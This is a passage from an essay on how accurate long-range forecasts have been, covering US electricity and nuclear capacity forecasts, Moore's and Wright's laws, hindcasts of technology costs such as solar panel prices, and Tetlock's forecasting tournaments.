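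In 1972 the Department of the Interior made a similar forecast for total energy use. It assumed that use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades, and would reach 201 exajoules in 2000 (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). The actual figure was 105, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *energy forecasting*. The department's figures imply a starting point of about 75 exajoules. Linear growth from there would have reached roughly 148, which again is closer to the actual figure but still much too high.

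Electricity demand had grown quickly partly because electricity kept getting cheaper. Better generating technology let utilities cut their rates, and lower rates brought in customers for the extra supply. From 1970 to 1982, however, average prices rose by about 4% a year after inflation, or about 60% in total. One of the main causes of demand growth had reversed, but forecasts based only on past demand could not account for this. In 1983 many small utilities still used trend analysis, while large ones used more complex methods, according to GAO's *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the federal government for Congress.

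### The NERC fan

From 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published a ten-year forecast of electricity demand every year. NERC explained in *Electric power supply and demand, 1984-1993* (1984) that its figures were the sum of individual utilities' forecasts. Plotted on a single chart, the successive forecasts fan out above actual demand, each less steep than the one before.

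The growth rates below come from a chart in *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory. The last column shows the level demand would reach after ten years at each rate.

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Demand after 10 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 174 |
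| 1978 | 5.2% | 166 |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 158 |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 148 |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 140 |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 134 |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 132 |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 128 |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 124 |

Some forecasting groups in the late 1970s expected electricity demand to grow about 6% a year over the next decade. NREL puts actual growth in the 1980s at about half that. Growth of 3% a year would raise demand by about 34% in ten years. The 1977 forecast was about 30% higher than this level and the 1980 forecast about 10% higher, while the 1982 forecast was about right.

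Utilities lowered their forecasts every year from 1977 to 1987, ten cuts in a row, according to *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993), the longer study behind the NREL brief. If forecasters use new information fully, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and the chance of ten consecutive cuts would be about one in a thousand. By around 1980, an outsider could have improved on the NERC forecast by assuming next year's would be lower.

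The utilities had reasons to be slow to revise their forecasts. Nobody could be sure in 1975 whether the country had entered a new era or was recovering from an oil shock and a recession. A utility that built too little risked blackouts, and *Electric Utilities* describes talk of possible shortages at a time when spare capacity was far above the recommended level. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that the utilities may not have anticipated the economic slowdown, and that they may have expected high prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

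Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, compared NERC's forecasts with those of simple statistical models, which is the right way to test whether anyone could have done better at the time. Lower forecasts were also in circulation. A 1978 filing by the Philadelphia Electric Company lists NERC's forecast of 5.2% growth a year alongside one of 4.1% from McGraw-Hill, a commercial forecaster. With actual growth of 3% a year, McGraw-Hill's figure would have been 11% too high after ten years and NERC's 24% too high.

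The later forecasts in the fan seem to have been too low. Demand revived in the second half of 1983, but utilities attributed this to the weather and lowered their growth forecasts for 1984 and 1985. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, an article from the time, argues that they may have overlooked the effect of falling real prices. Utilities had earlier treated slow growth as temporary too. In Public Utilities Fortnightly, *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* questioned whether the forecasts since 1983 deserved the confidence that consultants placed in them. A reply in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* disputed the article's claim that NERC had consistently underestimated growth, because the forecasts assume average temperatures while actual peaks depend on how hot the summer is. This is a fair objection to judging NERC by one hot year, but it would matter less over a decade.

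By the early 1990s utilities also had an incentive to forecast low. Hudson noted that a modest underestimate reduced the pressure from regulators to commit to large plants that might prove unnecessary. He also doubted NERC's new estimates of the uncertainty in its forecasts. In 1992 NERC gave an 80% probability that peak demand would grow by 0.7% to 2.9% a year until 2001. Its central forecast from 1980, 4.0% a year, was well outside this range.

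### Cancelled plants and unneeded ones

Between 1972 and 1983, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice as many as the coal units they cancelled, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Of the 246 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, they cancelled about 110. A typical large reactor of the time had a capacity of slightly more than 1 GW. Utilities had spent at least $50 million at each of 26 cancelled sites, for a total of almost $10 billion in 1982 dollars.

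Construction plans changed faster than long-range forecasts did. By the end of September 1974, less than a year after the oil embargo began, utilities had deferred work on 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. A utility that was short of money could postpone a reactor without revising its forecast of demand in 1985.

Bad demand forecasts account for only part of the $10 billion. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays*, a GAO review, lists slower demand growth first among five causes, followed by difficulties with finance, regulation, construction and the acceptability of nuclear power. Utilities needed fewer plants because demand was lower, but they cancelled many more nuclear units than coal ones mainly because of cost. In constant dollars, nuclear plants scheduled for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times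 as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled.

The figure also leaves out the plants that utilities finished but did not need. The utilities' reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to about 33% in 1982, after peaking at about 37%. At the 1973 margin, utilities would have needed roughly 50 GW less than the 580 GW they had in 1982. Customers had to pay for much of this surplus as well.

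*Nuclear plant cancellations*, a 1983 article in the journal *Energy*, reported that ratepayers and taxpayers bore most of the cost of the cancelled plants but had little or no control over the decisions to build them. GAO found that each successive forecast by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, predicted lower growth than the one before. In 1982 the TVA halted work on two reactors at Phipps Bend, one of them 29% complete, that would have had a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts. Abandoning them cost the TVA about $1.2 billion, according to Power Magazine.

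### Nuclear capacity in 2000

Forecasts of nuclear capacity were much further off than forecasts of electricity demand. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had about 98 GW that year, so even the low estimate was more than eight times too high. The low estimate was also slightly more than the country's total generating capacity from all sources in 2000.

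Errors this large usually come from multiplying several smaller ones. Another forecast from 1972 put total US capacity in 2000 at 1,500 GW, with 45% of it, or 675 GW, nuclear. Actual capacity was about 810 GW, of which about 12% was nuclear. The forecasters overestimated the total by a factor of almost two and the nuclear share by a factor of almost four, so their nuclear forecast was about seven times too high.

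Linear extrapolation would also have greatly overestimated nuclear capacity. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. If they had continued at that rate until 1990, they would have ordered about 600 reactors, with ten years to finish the last ones by 2000. At one GW each, that is six times the actual capacity in 2000. In fact, utilities placed no new orders after 1978.

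Forecasters made the same mistake internationally. According to many histories of nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, forecast in 1974 that the world would have roughly 4,500 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Actual capacity that year was about 350 GW.

A 1967 forecast for the European Economic Community came closer. In it, "installed power" grows a hundredfold, from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Muehlhauser quotes it as an example of a forecast precise enough to check, but the quotation doesn't specify the kind of power. It must mean nuclear power, because West Germany alone had more than ten times 3,700 megawatts of power stations in 1970, while 3,700 is about right for all the reactors in the Community's six member countries. Muehlhauser notes that some of the forecasts on his list are slight paraphrases, so the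 word "nuclear" may have been dropped.

Even the forecast's first figure would make no sense as total capacity. As a nuclear forecast, it was about four times too high, because the same six countries had about 90 GW in 2000, most of it in France. Their nuclear capacity still grew very fast, by a factor of 24 in thirty years, or about 11% a year, but the forecast required almost 17% a year.

### Ascher and assumption drag

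To examine whether better methods could prevent errors like these, the American political scientist William Ascher reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, economics, energy, transport and technology in *Forecasting* (1978). He found that accuracy depended mainly on a forecast's core assumptions, such as the birth rate in a population forecast or economic growth in an energy forecast, and much less on the method. A simple method could do about as well as an elaborate model if the core assumptions were right, and using an elaborate model did not make up for wrong ones.

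In the early 1980s, the Department of Energy reported that the United States needed many large new power stations. Its own model gave 2.49% a year as the most likely growth in demand, but the department used 3%. This change alone added more than 80,000 megawatts to the forecast, according to GAO's *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project* (1984). A more sophisticated model would not have prevented this, because the department chose the growth rate itself.

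Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for continuing to rely on a core assumption after evidence has shown it to be out of date. His examples included population forecasters who still assumed falling birth rates when the post-war baby boom was already visible in the statistics. The NERC fan fits this description well. The utilities adjusted their forecasts in response to each year's figures, but by much less than the figures justified, so part of the old growth rate remained in every forecast for about a decade.

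Assumption drag is much easier to recognise afterwards. A forecaster who abandons a trend after every bad year will often abandon it too soon, as utilities may have done when they gave up on fast growth in 1984. Ascher's comparison of methods also shares a weakness that Muehlhauser found in the other old studies, since nobody assigned the methods to the questions at random. But his finding explains the utilities' error in a way that a contrast between linear and exponential thinking cannot. They used an exponential curve, which suited the 1960s, and kept it after prices began to rise. A straight line through the same data would have reduced the error without correcting the assumption.

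### The Energy Information Administration's record

The March 2026 review by the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, describes the direction of the errors in its past projections and the reasons for them but no longer gives their average size. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives the average size by fuel and forecast horizon. The figures below are for the reference case, the agency's central projection. The first three rows and the coal consumption row cover editions since 1994, and the generation rows cover editions since 2007.

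| Quantity | Average error | Share too high | Spread of errors at 1 year | At 5 years | At 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Oil consumption | 10.5% | 72.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
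| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 97.8% | 6.1% | 18.2% | 24.8% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much they differ from one another. It can be small even when every projection is wrong. For example, the projections of gas-fired generation were nearly always too low, by 19.8% on average, but their spread at ten years was only 10% because they tended to miss by similar amounts.

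The forecast errors for coal and gas have the same explanation. From about 2008, drilling companies became much better at extracting gas from shale, and cheap gas displaced coal in power stations. The U.S. Energy Information Administration also publishes alternative cases to show how far the future might depart from its central one, but in some years gas production exceeded even the case that assumed abundant resources and faster technical progress.

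Some of the other errors come from the reference case's assumption that current laws stay as they are and temporary policies expire on schedule. New laws have generally made the country more efficient, so 96.2% of the projections of energy use per dollar of economic output were too high. The same assumption contributed to solar projections that were too low, because Congress kept extending tax credits that the projections assumed would end. The agency states the assumption and knows which way it tends to bias the results, so planners can correct for it.

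The EIA's errors on electricity are far smaller than the utilities' errors in the 1970s, but its task was also easier, because demand grew slowly for most of the period, before data centres began to push it up again. Total US energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. A forecast of no change made then would have been close to the outcome, but the EIA kept projecting growth.

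## Moore's law, experience curves and tests on past data, 1965 to now

While American utilities were planning for electricity demand to double every ten years, chip makers began planning for the number of components on a chip to double every year or two. The utilities' trend broke within a decade, but the chip makers' lasted about half a century. Both groups extrapolated exponential growth, so the shape of the curve doesn't explain why only the chip makers forecast well.

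### Moore's forecast and his revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also makes more chips defective. So at any time, there is a number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

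Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The museum's biography of Moore adds that the forecast was originally meant to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex circuits. But Moore also had an engineering argument. Manufacturers were already precise enough to fit 65,000 components on a quarter of a square inch, and he knew of no physical barrier to making such chips reliably.

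The number of components on a chip doubled nine times in the following ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Moore's forecast of ten doublings was therefore about twice the actual number, or one year early. A straight-line forecast that repeated the last year's increase every year would have given fewer than 400 components in 1975, when the actual number was above 30,000.

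By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he plotted the most complex chips on sale instead of those with the cheapest components, and split the growth in complexity since 1959 into three parts.

| Source of growth | Contribution, 1959–1975 | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | the same rate |
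| Finer lines and spaces | about 32-fold | the same rate |
| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100-fold | at most another 4-fold |

The third source was nearly exhausted because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left. The first two together had contributed a factor of 640 in sixteen years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. According to *Moore's Law proposed*, by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, growth then continued at about that rate for 40 years, which is a million-fold increase.

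Moore lowered his forecast growth rate while the old rate still fitted the data, because he had worked out what was causing the growth. Most utilities had extended their trend without analyzing what caused it.

### The chip roadmaps

From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, brought together engineers from chip companies, equipment suppliers and universities to write a shared roadmap. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Each edition covered about the next fifteen years. The engineers used Moore's law to project the chips for a given year, then worked out what the industry would need to make them, such as narrower lines or purer materials. They marked in red any requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that suppliers and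 researchers could see the gaps.

This was useful because no company makes everything that a new generation of chips needs. A lens maker won't spend years on a new machine unless it expects chip makers to be ready to buy it, and chip makers can't plan a factory without knowing when the machine will arrive. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on DNA data, describes an industry that planned its research and development cycles around Moore's law.

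The roadmaps made large errors in both directions. The 1994 edition forecast lines 0.18 micrometres wide in 2001 and 0.13 micrometres in 2004, but manufacturers reached these widths in about 1999 and 2001. The published dates may have contributed to the error by giving every company a schedule to beat. The 2001 edition greatly overestimated speed. It forecast that the fastest clocks on a chip would run at almost 29 gigahertz in 2016, when ordinary desktop processors ran at about 4. Moore had argued in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. This stayed roughly true for four decades, until engineers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors.

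The engineering society IEEE, which reprinted Moore's article in 2006, called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. As with the studies that the US Air Force commissioned from 1945, the accuracy of a forecast that guides spending is weak evidence of foresight. If the industry had agreed on a doubling every three years, suppliers might have invested more slowly and made that forecast come true instead. The period from 1965 to 1975 is better evidence, because Moore made his first forecast long before the industry organised itself to meet it. Agreeing on a target was also not enough to meet it, since the whole industry shared the clock-speed target and missed it by a factor of seven.

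When the last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, only four companies were making the most advanced chips, down from about nineteen in 2001, largely because factories had become so expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* mentions a rule of thumb that the cost of building one doubles about every four years, which is a thirteen-fold rise in fifteen years. Four rivals had less reason to publish a common plan. Their customers also wanted different things, such as low power use in phones and high throughput in data centres, so a single schedule suited fewer of them. The final edition forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being worthwhile after about 2021. Companies have kept adding transistors since then, partly by stacking components and joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

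### Two laws of falling cost

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. In symbols, the cost after t years is

p = p₀ × e^(μt),

where p₀ is the cost at the start and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. For solar panels μ is about −0.10, so each year's price is e^(−0.10), or about 90%, of the previous year's.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed a different law in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. In Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost depends on cumulative production x, which is the number of units ever made:

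p = c × x^ω,

where c is the cost of the first unit and ω is a negative number. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^ω. If ω is −0.32, this is 0.80, so cost falls by 20% per doubling, the figure that early studies tended to find. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put ω at −0.38 for solar panels, a fall of 23% per doubling.

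The difference matters for policy. If making more of a technology lowers its cost, a government can make it cheaper by buying it early, but if the cost falls with time regardless of production, the government can save money by waiting.

Past data rarely show whether Moore's law or the experience curve is right, because cumulative production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(rt), an experience curve with price proportional to x^ω makes price proportional to e^(ωrt), which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues found that r was 0.318 and ω was −0.380, so ωr was −0.121. They got the same value for μ when they estimated it from prices alone.

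Fluctuations in annual production do little to help separate the laws, because one unusual year barely changes the total of everything ever made. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that if annual production grows by about 10% a year with random fluctuations, growth in the cumulative total fluctuates less than a quarter as much.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years, and annual production then stops growing. The next doubling takes almost three years, the one after that almost six, and the third more than eleven. The next three cost reductions of 20% would therefore take about twenty years under Wright's law, compared with six under Moore's law.

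People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so even a clear link between production and cost would not show which causes which. The Second World War is a useful test because governments ordered weapons to win the war, not because the weapons had become cheap. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of that period which found that higher demand lowered prices, and that Wright's law and a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well.

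### Hindcasting 53 technologies

A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at an earlier date, so researchers can immediately compare it with what happened. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used hindcasts to test how far to trust extrapolated cost trends. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

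They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K. The shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price. If a shortage has pushed the price 20% above its past trend, the forecast for every later year is 20% higher too. The more common approach is to fit a line through all the past data and treat departures from it as temporary, which implies that the price will return to the line.

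For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of costs, which contain five yearly changes, and used the average change as their estimate of μ. They extended this rate up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with the actual costs. They repeated this, moving forward one year each time, and made 6,391 forecasts in total.

Two things make such a forecast wrong. New shocks accumulate, and over τ years their total has a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also imperfect, because it is an average of only m noisy changes, and this average has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the yearly rate is repeated every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. In the simple case where the shocks are independent, adding the two parts gives

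error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the past record. Beyond that, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true trend. The table applies the formula to a technology with a K of 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels. In about 95% of cases, the actual cost should be within the factor shown, above or below the central forecast.

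| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.5 |

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks in neighbouring years tending to go in the same direction, and they added a parameter for it. With a value of 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. This match is less impressive because they chose the value to fit the errors, and the average they measured in the individual cost records was only about 0.25.

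Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 16, the most they tested in the main analysis. If rates of progress had often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse. At the longest horizons, these technologies progressed slightly more slowly than in the simple exponential forecasts, although the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

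### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond used 33 past yearly changes in the natural logarithm of the price, which had a mean (μ) of −0.10 and a standard deviation (K) of 0.15. At that average rate the logarithm falls by 1.0 in ten years, so the central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1.0), or $0.30 per watt.

The range depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. Multiplying the square root of this, 3.61, by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.54. Two standard deviations are 1.08, and e^1.08 is about 3. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by this factor gives a range of about $0.10 to $0.89. Allowing for shocks that run in the same direction, with the value of 0.63, widens the range to about $0.07 to $1.29.

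Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual price in 2023 at about $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, which is roughly $0.23 in the 2013 dollars used in the forecast. The central forecast was about 30% too high, but the actual price was well inside both ranges. The ranges are wide because solar prices had been erratic, especially in the early 2000s, when they rose far above their trend.

Extrapolating solar panel prices in a straight line would have produced forecasts that were too low. Prices were falling by 10% a year, which came to about nine cents in the year to 2013. Subtracting nine cents every year would have made panels free within ten years. When a cost is falling, linear extrapolation therefore gives lower forecasts than exponential extrapolation. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of energy and the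 economy have overestimated the cost of renewable technologies. Linear extrapolation can't explain these overestimates. The modellers must have expected the decline to slow down, or started from prices that were already out of date.

### Does production predict cost better than time?

In *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012), Gotway Bailey, Bui and colleagues tested forecasts against the past prices of 62 technologies and found that those based on production were more accurate than those based on time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first. Farmer and Lafond describe that result as roughly a tie between Wright's law and Moore's law.

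Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 products, this time treating both Moore's law and Wright's law as random walks. When one law overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. But its forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Errors in those predictions could easily cancel such a small advantage.

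These four studies agree partly because they share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist now at Oxford, and draw largely on the same database. A test by an independent group using new data would be stronger.

### Experts against models

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared statistical forecasts with expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate a future cost and a range around it. For six energy technologies with earlier expert estimates, they made forecasts from past dates using Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites the models' better performance in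 arguing that experts perform poorly when asked for costs directly.

Experts have also been too optimistic about cost. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

A model based on past costs is of little use for a technology that has barely been built. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues tested an alternative in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then used the answers to estimate how quickly its cost would fall. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

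### From single technologies to energy systems

Way and colleagues used these methods to estimate the cost of the world's future energy supply. They made probabilistic forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, and compared three scenarios. They found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even without counting climate damage. The forecast costs depend on how much of each technology is deployed, so the estimated saving depends on production causing costs to fall. If costs fell with time alone, a country could wait and buy the cheaper equipment without paying for the expensive early units.

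Baumgärtner and Farmer found that forecasting the cost of a technology as a whole can hide a coming slowdown in its decline. They compiled costs for solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68, and separated the cost of the main equipment from the other costs of building a plant, such as installation and permits. For solar, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen.

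If turbines make up half the cost of a wind farm and only they get cheaper, by 4% a year, the total cost falls by 2% in the first year and by less each year after that, never dropping below half its starting level. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and still be $43 in 2050. In 1975, Moore split the growth in chip complexity into parts in much the same way and found that one of them couldn't continue.

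For solar they expect about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling exponentially with time. If solar and wind production kept growing at its past rate, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, that slowdown would raise the expected cost of solar in 2050 to $12 to $15. None of these figures includes the cost of storing electricity for nights and windless days.

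Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared their forecasts with about 570 scenario projections from the large energy and climate models that the IPCC uses. For solar, 85% of the projections were above their central forecast. Many projections started from prices that were already too high, and correcting this removed most of the gap. This resembles Ascher's assumption drag, except that the outdated assumption was the current price instead of a growth rate. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections are still too pessimistic, particularly for solar panels and batteries.

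The choice of model can matter as much as the data. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts of electrolyser costs depend on whether experience with one design, or in one region, is assumed to lower costs in others. Different reasonable assumptions produced substantially different forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost for each doubling of experience.

### Selection and broken trends

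Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies that had improved. The 13 they excluded included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which became about 13% more expensive each year in their data. They used each technology's whole record to decide which to keep, and no forecaster has that information in advance. A planner choosing between reactors and solar panels in 1970 didn't know that only solar power would get cheaper.

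The sample was also far from typical of technology in general. The researchers used whatever cost records they could find, and people tend to publish cost curves for products that succeed. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, many with fewer than twenty years of data. Lafond and colleagues, who used almost the same sample, warn that it is probably strongly biased. Farmer and Lafond found that their results changed little when they removed half the technologies at random, but this check can't correct for technologies that were never in the database.

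Some of the 53 records contain breaks, where a trend changed direction or speed, and the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is more reassuring for someone who invests in dozens of technologies than for someone who depends on one.

The error formula can also greatly understate the uncertainty of a forecast if a trend has been steady. Suppose an American utility had used it in 1972, with twelve years of demand growth averaging 7.1% a year and varying by about two percentage points from year to year. The standard deviation of its ten-year forecast would have been less than 9%. Demand actually grew by about 2.6% a year, which left it five standard deviations below the forecast, a miss that should practically never happen under the model. The formula estimates uncertainty from past fluctuations,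 and demand had fluctuated little while electricity was getting cheaper.

### Forecasting cost and forecasting use

All of these tests are about cost. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and they gave no error range for production. The use of solar panels also depends on factors that hardly affect their price, such as grid connections and planning rules. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a study of products such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, notes that projections of their use often fail to match actual use, even when modellers try to be realistic.

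In an appendix to their paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy from 1983 to 2013, which had averaged 42.5% a year. Solar supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy at the time, and at that rate it would supply 20% by 2027. They presented this as an illustration, not a tested forecast. Solar generation has since grown by a little under 30% a year, but its share of the world's energy was still only a few per cent in the mid-2020s. Extending the trend in use would therefore have overestimated solar's share several times over, although the same paper's method for forecasting cost gave a price for 2023 within about 30% of the actual one. Official projections of solar power, by contrast, were far too low.

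## Forecasting tournaments and audits of old forecasts, 1984 to 2023

Researchers can test a cost formula immediately by running it on old data. They can't test experts this way, because experts already know what happened. They have to collect experts' predictions and wait for the outcomes, or find predictions that were published long ago. Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in 1984, and from 2011 the US defence department paid auditors to find old ones.

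### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them about countries inside and outside their own field. He might ask whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, or whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later. The experts gave each possible answer a probability between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1.

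Tetlock scored the answers for calibration, measured as an average squared gap, and for discrimination, also known as resolution. To measure resolution, he grouped the forecasts that had the same probability and counted how often the events in each group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the share of all the events that happened, so higher is better. Both scores enter the Brier score:

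Brier score = calibration + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which is also the score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time. In the earlier example, a panel gave five devices an 80% chance and five a 40% chance, and four of the first group and one of the second arrived. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. The two groups' frequencies, 80% and 20%, are each 30 percentage points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. The panel's calibration score is 0.02, so the formula gives 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.18, the same score as before.

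The experts struggled to forecast better in their own field than people from other fields did, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolated base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Popular accounts took this to mean that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that reading.

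Accuracy also fell as the forecast horizon lengthened, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. Muehlhauser checked the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found that expert accuracy had dropped less by the fifth year than he had assumed from the common claim that it falls towards chance.

### The Good Judgment Project

In his next study, Tetlock tried to improve forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored the accuracy of their probability estimates.

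Some volunteers took a short course on habits such as starting from a base rate. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that this training improved accuracy by 8–12%. The project also picked out its most accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, and the gain from selecting them was 25–40%. Some of that gain may come from teamwork, because the superforecasters worked in teams, sharing information and criticising each other's reasoning.

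The project then combined the volunteers' answers. A plain average cancels out random mistakes, but it can be too close to 50% when people know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. If they found the same evidence, the right combined answer is 70%. If they found independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 2.33, and together they raise the probability to 84%. The project's algorithms therefore pushed the average further towards 0% or 100%.

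Some of this should apply to technology too. Averaging several independent judgements takes little effort, and base rates are as useful for inventions as for elections. The better forecasters in short-range studies also revised their estimates more sensibly, considered more counterarguments and distinguished finer degrees of uncertainty. These habits are useful however far ahead the forecast looks.

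The percentages may not carry over to long-range forecasts, because most of the project's questions looked only one to six months ahead. If a technology doubles every two years, a forecaster who assumes that every quarter will repeat the last quarter's increase will be less than 1% too low after three months, but too low by a factor of about seven after ten years. Results on three-month questions therefore can't show whether a forecaster understands exponential growth.

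### Forecasts 25 years old

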